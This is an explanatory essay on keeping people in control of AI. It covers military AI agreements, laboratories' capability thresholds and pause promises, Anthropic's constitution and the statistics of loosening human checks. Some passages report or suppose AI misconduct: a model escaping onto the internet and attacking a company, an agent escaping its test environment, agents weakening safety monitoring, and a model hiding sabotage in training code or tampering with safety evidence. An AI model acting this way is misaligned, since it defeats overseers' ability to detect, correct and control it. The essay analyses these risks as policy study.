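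"Appropriate" can mean very different things. A ship under missile attack may have no time for a sailor to approve each shot, so the directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior review. The captain still exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the system on. On a slower mission against people on land, appropriate judgment might require an officer to examine every target. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the directive a conditional boundary whose condition is not specified. It requires realistic testing but sets no error rate at which a commander may leave target selection to the weapon.

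Nuclear weapons have the clearest fixed boundary. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the two countries' first such statement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

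The statement doesn't depend on how well AI performs, so a more reliable AI system would not weaken it. But it covers only the decision to launch, so an AI system could still detect the apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The people who caught the false alarm of 1980 had something to compare the warning with. If the system also combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, the president would control the launch but would have no such check.

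The agreement reported in November 2026 is broader and much vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his remarks more fully, and they contain two different rules. Bessent said that people should be involved in "any" military decision the AI makes, and also that the AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

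These rules would permit different things. If a drone picks out and destroys a single truck, the rule about any military decision requires a person to be part of that decision, while the rule about major actions may not. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who receives a report an hour later is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, where they could work out the details, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

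Negotiations among a larger group of countries have been slow. On 21 November 2026, the members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to hold further talks, aiming to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. All 128 member states must consent, so any one of them can block a stricter text.

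Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only weak limits. Most of the world's countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set a clear rule for a hundred countries without binding the ones that make most of the weapons.

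### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to set a boundary for the US military. It had supplied Claude for classified work under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

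Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two refusals. He described mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would hold even if Claude never made a mistake. He objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because today's leading systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and he added that the necessary safeguards did not exist yet. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

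The Pentagon could accept the argument that autonomous weapons are unreliable without conceding that they are wrong in principle, and both sides could test it. But the argument only works until the weapons are "reliable enough", and Amodei's statement included no figure for that. Once the military had test results it found convincing, Anthropic would have to dispute the tests or find another reason to object. Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly answer for a machine's killings would apply whatever the tests showed. A company that holds such a view should say so early, since it will look opportunistic if it changes its reason just after the weapon passes.

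Pentagon officials said they had no wish to use weapons without human involvement. Their best argument was that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. This has some merit, as few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to choose which missions its planes may fly. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a product fails, and a company can normally decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe. The dispute was so bitter partly because the law left a gap. If "appropriate levels of human judgment" had been clearly defined, Anthropic would have had less reason to write a definition into its contract.

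### Approval at a thousand targets a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A single officer approving all of them without sleeping would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each.

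The pace alone doesn't prove that approval was a formality. With 20 officers on duty at all times, each target could have had almost half an hour of an officer's time. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. To judge the approvals, an outsider would need to know how many people gave them, how long they spent, what they could see and how often they rejected a target.

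Even good reviewers let more mistakes through as the number of targets rises. Suppose 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those. At 50 targets a day, a wrong strike happens about once every five days, and at 1,000 it happens four times a day. A commander who uses AI to strike 20 times as many targets therefore needs a much higher catch rate to keep the number of wrong strikes from growing.

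One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek said press reports citing US officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It also said the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

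These accounts may be compatible. If the record of the site was years out of date, the software could have displayed it as designed, and an officer could have approved the strike in good faith. More time with the same file would not have helped that officer, though a recent photograph might have. The report of ignored warnings suggests a different failure, in which somebody had the right information but it did not reach or persuade the person who could stop the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can tell how much the software, the intelligence or the pace contributed.

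Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. This shows a problem with boundaries that a supplier sets by contract. Anthropic could forbid the military to let Claude select and attack targets without a person, but it apparently could not see how much that person contributed to the decision.

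### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

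Burnham worries mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, so approving individual actions is only part of what he means by control. But the proposal doesn't specify whether a person must approve such a system's work, monitor it or merely be able to shut it down. An AI laboratory could claim to meet the principle whether it made a person approve every experiment or let its models design their successors overnight with an engineer able to shut them down.

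The guardrail that AI does what "we want" also leaves "we" undefined. A developer, its customers and an elected government may want different things, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which suggests that they would settle such conflicts, but governments also disagree with one another.

The most serious difficulty is technical. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, sent to Burnham the day before his announcement. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If they are right, no developer can currently guarantee the first half of Burnham's first guardrail, so the guardrail depends on the second half, which is noticing trouble and stepping in.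 The proposal sets no standard for how quickly or reliably people must be able to do that, and no consequence for a developer that can't.

The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which may close some of these gaps. For now, Burnham is asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing. Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A developer that declined Burnham's request would therefore not be breaking any dedicated British AI law.

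## Capability thresholds in AI laboratories' own rules

AI laboratories mostly set their own limits on how much research they may hand over to their models. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. When a model reaches a listed capability, the company is supposed to add those safeguards, so a capability threshold is a condition for tightening safeguards.

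The cost argument instead favors less oversight as a system becomes more capable. The payments agent made fewer mistakes as it improved, until the clerk's check cost more than it saved. Both arguments can be sound, because a more capable system may fail less often but do far more damage when it fails.

One system can also meet both kinds of threshold at once. Suppose an agent writes training code at an AI laboratory. An engineer reviews each change at a cost of $50 and catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. An ordinary bug wastes $2,000 of computing time. If 5 per cent of changes contain a bug, the review prevents an average loss of $60 per change, a net saving of $10. If a new model cuts the bug rate to 0.5 per cent, the review prevents only $6 of loss and costs $44 more than it saves. On these figures, the engineer should no longer review every change.

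But the new model may also be skilled enough to hide a flaw that corrupts the next model. Suppose such a flaw would do $1 billion of harm, and engineers caught hidden flaws as often as bugs. The review would then pay for itself if more than one change in 12 million contained a hidden flaw. The laboratory can't infer from a good record on ordinary bugs that sabotage is rarer than that. Engineers would probably catch hidden flaws less often than bugs, since the model would have designed them to escape notice. The laboratory could reasonably drop the line-by-line review if it spent the money on restricting what the agent can change and testing its goals, but dropping the review without adding other safeguards would be a mistake.

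### Three frameworks on AI that does AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appeared in April 2026.

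| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: each researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | As worded in version 3.0: AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |
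| Response | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's aims, risk reports with outside review | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development as well | A safety case before general release or large-scale internal use; strong protection against theft of the model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer judge the risk; the board approves changes to the policy | An internal advisory group recommends and the company's leadership decides | Internal governance bodies |

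Anthropic's test of progress is strict. It requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year achieves what would otherwise take two. If progress normally brought a ninefold gain a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic compares the current rate with the one it would have expected, and also with the fastest it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

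The second half of the test is easier to meet, because Anthropic counts the threshold as reached if it is "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the gain. If a laboratory automates its research in the same year that it doubles its staff, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The plausibility standard is sensible for a rule that tightens safeguards, since doubt leads to more protection, but Anthropic also judges what is plausible.

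OpenAI faced this problem of self-assessment in July 2026, over its separate threshold for cyberattacks. One of its models had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, and Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the model had reached the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that only a more severe kind of vulnerability would qualify. OpenAI has since announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will sometimes add unnecessary safeguards, but it won't have to wait for a disaster to confirm that a model has crossed the threshold.

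For AI research, OpenAI has had less outside help with that judgement. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the safety report for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. Its other objection is that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. This second gap may matter more, because even if an outside evaluator established that a model had reached the threshold, OpenAI would still be free to choose the response.

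Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds. This matters because a model can speed up AI research without any customer using it. Version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework added lower "tracked" levels to give earlier warning. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but finds the new governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

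All three companies can rewrite their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management. A threshold therefore binds the company only until its board agrees to move it. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be a good sign in a field that changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of the differences. OpenAI has said that it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

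### How much research the laboratories already delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents completed tasks from researchers unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent.

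Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single rule for "research tasks" would therefore be too strict for the first job or too loose for the second.

These percentages measure success only on the tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they assign. If researchers learned in the summer which jobs agents do badly and stopped delegating those, the success rate would rise even if the model had not changed. If they began delegating harder work, the success rate would understate the improvement.

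Other measures have similar problems. In September OpenAI said that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent finding a better way to train models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, but this figure doesn't measure results either.

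OpenAI's survey of its researchers comes closer to measuring dependence. The median researcher would hypothetically have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the answer suggests that having to withdraw its agents for safety reasons would seriously set back a laboratory's research.

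None of these figures shows whether AI progress has doubled, which is the condition in Anthropic's threshold. An agent could complete nearly every two-hour task while research still waited weeks for computing power. The evaluation group METR also doubts that measurement is keeping up. The full title of its November study, which was based on public models, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A threshold is less useful if the tests for it stop working just as models approach it.

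### A threshold reached in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had concluded in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

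Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling in the pace of research as well as an observed one, so the company can reach the threshold before any released model does. This gives it time to set up monitoring and other safeguards before the doubling happens.

The early decision leaves some doubt about what Anthropic now has to do. The company must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. Read literally, this rule might not require review of a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 if the company has crossed the threshold but the model has not. However, Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold include outside review anyway, and it would be odd to declare the danger early but delay the review. A rule that set a due date for each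 safeguard would remove the doubt.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next capability threshold, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise.

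Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter alone.

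Anthropic has retained part of the old promise. It will delay development if it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

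SaferAI, an organisation that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", according to the summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. The summary also gives the main argument against the change, which is that a promise to pause is a commitment device. Such a promise is valuable because it binds a company when breaking it would be profitable. The promise that remains applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is when pausing would put it at the least disadvantage. In a close race, the company would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up.

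The critics are right that the policy is much weaker than it was, but that doesn't prove that one company pausing alone would make the world safer. A pause could do a lot of good if rivals also slow down or governments step in. If rivals carry on, it mainly changes who builds the dangerous system first. A company that promises unconditionally to pause commits itself without knowing how rivals and governments will respond.

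Recent events suggest that laboratories can tolerate short pauses. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither company has shown that it would continue a pause for a year while a rival overtook it. A pause in releases also does not by itself stop a laboratory from using an unreleased model for research.

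### Supervising AI that builds AI

Amodei supports automating whole tasks, but not having AI build its successors without adequate human supervision. According to Anthropic's policy, a system used widely within a laboratory could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. Unlike an error in a single payment, a bad aim in one model could pass into the next, and the tests that should reveal it might come from the same model. The policy therefore recommends that laboratories at this threshold consider whether AI has manipulated much of their key evidence.

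The other reason is the pace of AI progress. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If that pace doubles, the company would have to report twice as often to keep the same amount of progress between reports. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI. The logs would be too long for people to read. But the AI that searches them may share blind spots with the AI that did the work, so the plan needs deliberately planted errors to measure how many the search catches, and some protection against a model recognising those errors.

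In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers from AI that accelerates AI research and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

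### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Besides binding itself with a safety framework, Anthropic tries to build a boundary into its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct AI, and to put this before its own broader ethical judgement if the two conflict. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

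Anthropic argues that because training is imperfect, a model could have harmful values without knowing it. Claude might also be right that resisting correction would do good in some case, and might even be in a position to know it, but people don't have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. Deferring to people sometimes loses a benefit if Claude's values are good, but it gives people the chance to discover and fix those values if they are bad.

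Anthropic expects to let AI act alone in more situations as trust grows. It treats giving AI irrevocable power over high-stakes matters as a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now. Most of the boundary therefore depends on trust, but Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify what track record or test would justify loosening it. Such a test would also be hard to design, because a model with bad values would have a reason to behave well until it had more freedom.

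A written constitution can't guarantee any of this, because training may fail to instil it. In October OpenAI, which trains its models differently, described two agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A laboratory therefore needs controls that work even if its model ignores every instruction to respect them.

### A shared limit on capability

On 22 November Pachocki went further, proposing that laboratories agree on a limit to capability itself. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The two wrote that they would rather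 never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word fragment in a test document, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. Over n fragments, the loss is

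loss = −(1/n)·Σ ln p

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The earlier model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training, before the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

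Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published objections on 4 December. Each laboratory measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at one company can't be compared with 0.76 at another. More seriously, loss doesn't reflect training after the first stage. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity would not have distinguished them, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

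Kaplan also expects that if a limit stopped laboratories from improving the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". A laboratory might then stay below the limit and still build a more capable and less predictable system.

Laboratories could fix the first problem fairly easily by having an outside body keep one secret set of test documents and run every model on it. Fixing the second would require them to limit later training too, or to add a measure of finished models. Perplexity could still be part of such an agreement, because laboratories can measure it before spending months on further training.

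Altman and Brockman leave the most important terms open. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they don't set the threshold, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair so far, because a laboratory could endorse both principles today without changing anything it does. But a limit that moves only after a laboratory proves its safeguards could be very strict, so the criticism is too harsh on the idea itself.

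### Assessors inside the laboratories

If laboratories judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds, outsiders need to see enough to dispute the results. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

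An assessor who can talk to a laboratory's researchers might learn things that no outside test of a finished model would reveal, such as that the laboratory had stopped reviewing most of its agents' code. But METR can only publish its findings and, unlike a bank regulator, cannot order changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so an assessor who disagrees has to persuade them, the board or the public.

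Access also depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews of its risk reports reduce this problem by excluding organisations with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also aims to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies, and the Trust must approve each reviewer. Even so, a reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. The Rupture Brief observes that Kaplan's reply to OpenAI mentions embedded evaluators, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays on a shared limit includes outside checks. OpenAI already has embedded evaluators, so it could have them verify the limit.

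## How much evidence justifies loosening a check

Singapore's guidance and Anthropic's constitution both let an AI system's autonomy grow as it proves reliable, but neither states how long a clean record has to be. Statistics can give a minimum. If an agent fails each action independently with probability p, its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions on average has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 without a failure, so a clean run of 100 is almost no evidence that the true failure rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. The same agent has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the rate is lower.

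Statisticians often use 5 per cent as the cut-off. They look for the failure rate at which a record this good would have had only a 5 per cent chance, and call that rate the 95 per cent upper bound. With no failures, the bound satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the payments company needs about 30,000 error-free payments, or 60 working days at 500 a day. A claim of fewer than one in a million would require about 3 million, which would take 24 years. If one payment fails, the number needed for the one-in-10,000 claim rises to about 47,000. A company that drops human approval after 200 error-free payments can rule out only error rates above 1.5 per cent.

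The bound is the worst rate that fits the record reasonably well, so the agent may be much better. A good agent can also fail the test. One that averages one mistake per 20,000 payments, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a mistake. A company that doesn't want to reject good agents needs a longer trial that allows for a few mistakes.

It also has to fix the length of the trial beforehand. Suppose the finance director restarts the count after every mistake and removes the check as soon as the agent reaches 30,000 clean payments. An agent that averages one mistake per 10,000 payments would pass after about 190,000 payments on average, or 380 working days, without having improved at all. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo warn of the same problem with crash statistics in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash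 Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They recommend that researchers set the reporting period before any analysis and publish in advance when they expect to have enough data.

The rule of three assumes somebody notices every failure. If the clerk catches only 60 per cent of wrong payments and nobody discovers the rest, the company needs about 50,000 apparently clean payments instead of 30,000. If the catch rate falls to 14 per cent, it needs about 214,000. A careless reviewer therefore makes the agent look safer when the company is deciding whether it still needs a reviewer.

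The company also has to count only the kind of action the check covers. Thirty thousand correct payments are little evidence of how well the agent handles requests to change bank details. If it receives ten of those requests a month, a year without a mistake still leaves an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on its error rate for them.

### Small errors in long tasks

Small error rates at each step can make an agent unreliable over a long task. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, an agent completes a 1,000-step task about 37 per cent of the time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a shorter example, in which an agent with 95 per cent reliability per step has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 steps.

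Agents can succeed more often than this formula implies, although Alenezi calls it an upper bound on what happens in practice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes over 1,000 tasks of 1,000 steps each. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37 per cent of the tasks succeed. If they all fall in 100 unusually difficult tasks, 90 per cent succeed. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake. The formula is a fair warning about long tasks, but a company should measure the task success rate directly instead of calculating it from the error rate per step.

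Counting steps rather than tasks also makes a record look longer than it is. A million clean steps may be only 1,000 clean tasks, which supports a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent per task. Removing a checkpoint also lets errors build up over more steps. With a check every 100 steps, the reviewer would find no errors in the latest 100 about 90 per cent of the time, and would otherwise have to redo at most 100 steps. Without the checks, a mistake in the first 100 steps of a task could spoil the remaining 900.

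### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driving has the most extensive public record of machines acting without a person. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

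That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a trial with a good chance of showing it would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

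Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. It had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

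The human injury figure is adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, driverless cars are often empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt, which may also bias the comparison. But Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent rarer.

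Outside researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin they had 4 per cent more, but the sample was small. The study depended on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

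The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate is therefore strong, but it doesn't yet show a lower death rate. Scanlon and colleagues give the American road death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would now need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo has driven further than that, but Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) records that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. Even if it were the only one, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

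The national death rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published record covers only city streets. The national rate is based on deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash, so comparing vehicles with deaths can make a company look more dangerous than it is. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

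The company may have enough evidence fairly soon. It drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, far more than Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet could have driven in that time. But test-driving could not have provided this evidence. The company gathered it while carrying paying passengers, after regulators had already let it remove the driver.

### When a good record does not carry over

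More data of the same kind may not help evaluate a different claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, in the case of driverless cars, that extra data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. For example, a regulator would learn very little about how the cars drive in snow from another 100 million miles on dry city streets.

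When the model is updated, the existing record becomes weaker evidence about the system now in use. Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software because separating them would leave too few for each. The combined miles are reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but they can't prove that the latest version is as safe as the average, so Waymo also tests each release separately. The payments company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the developer updates the agent every month, each version makes only about 10,500 payments, which is enough to support an error rate below 1 in 3,500 but not below 1 in 10,000. Alenezi notes that a provider may update the model underneath an agent, so a company may not get to choose when its record goes out of date.

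A system's record can also become less reliable as evidence when its work gets harder, even if the system itself hasn't changed. According to Scanlon and colleagues, one driverless service in San Francisco did its early testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30 per cent above that average. Similarly, a payments agent that moves from $1,000 to $50,000 invoices may face more determined forgers.

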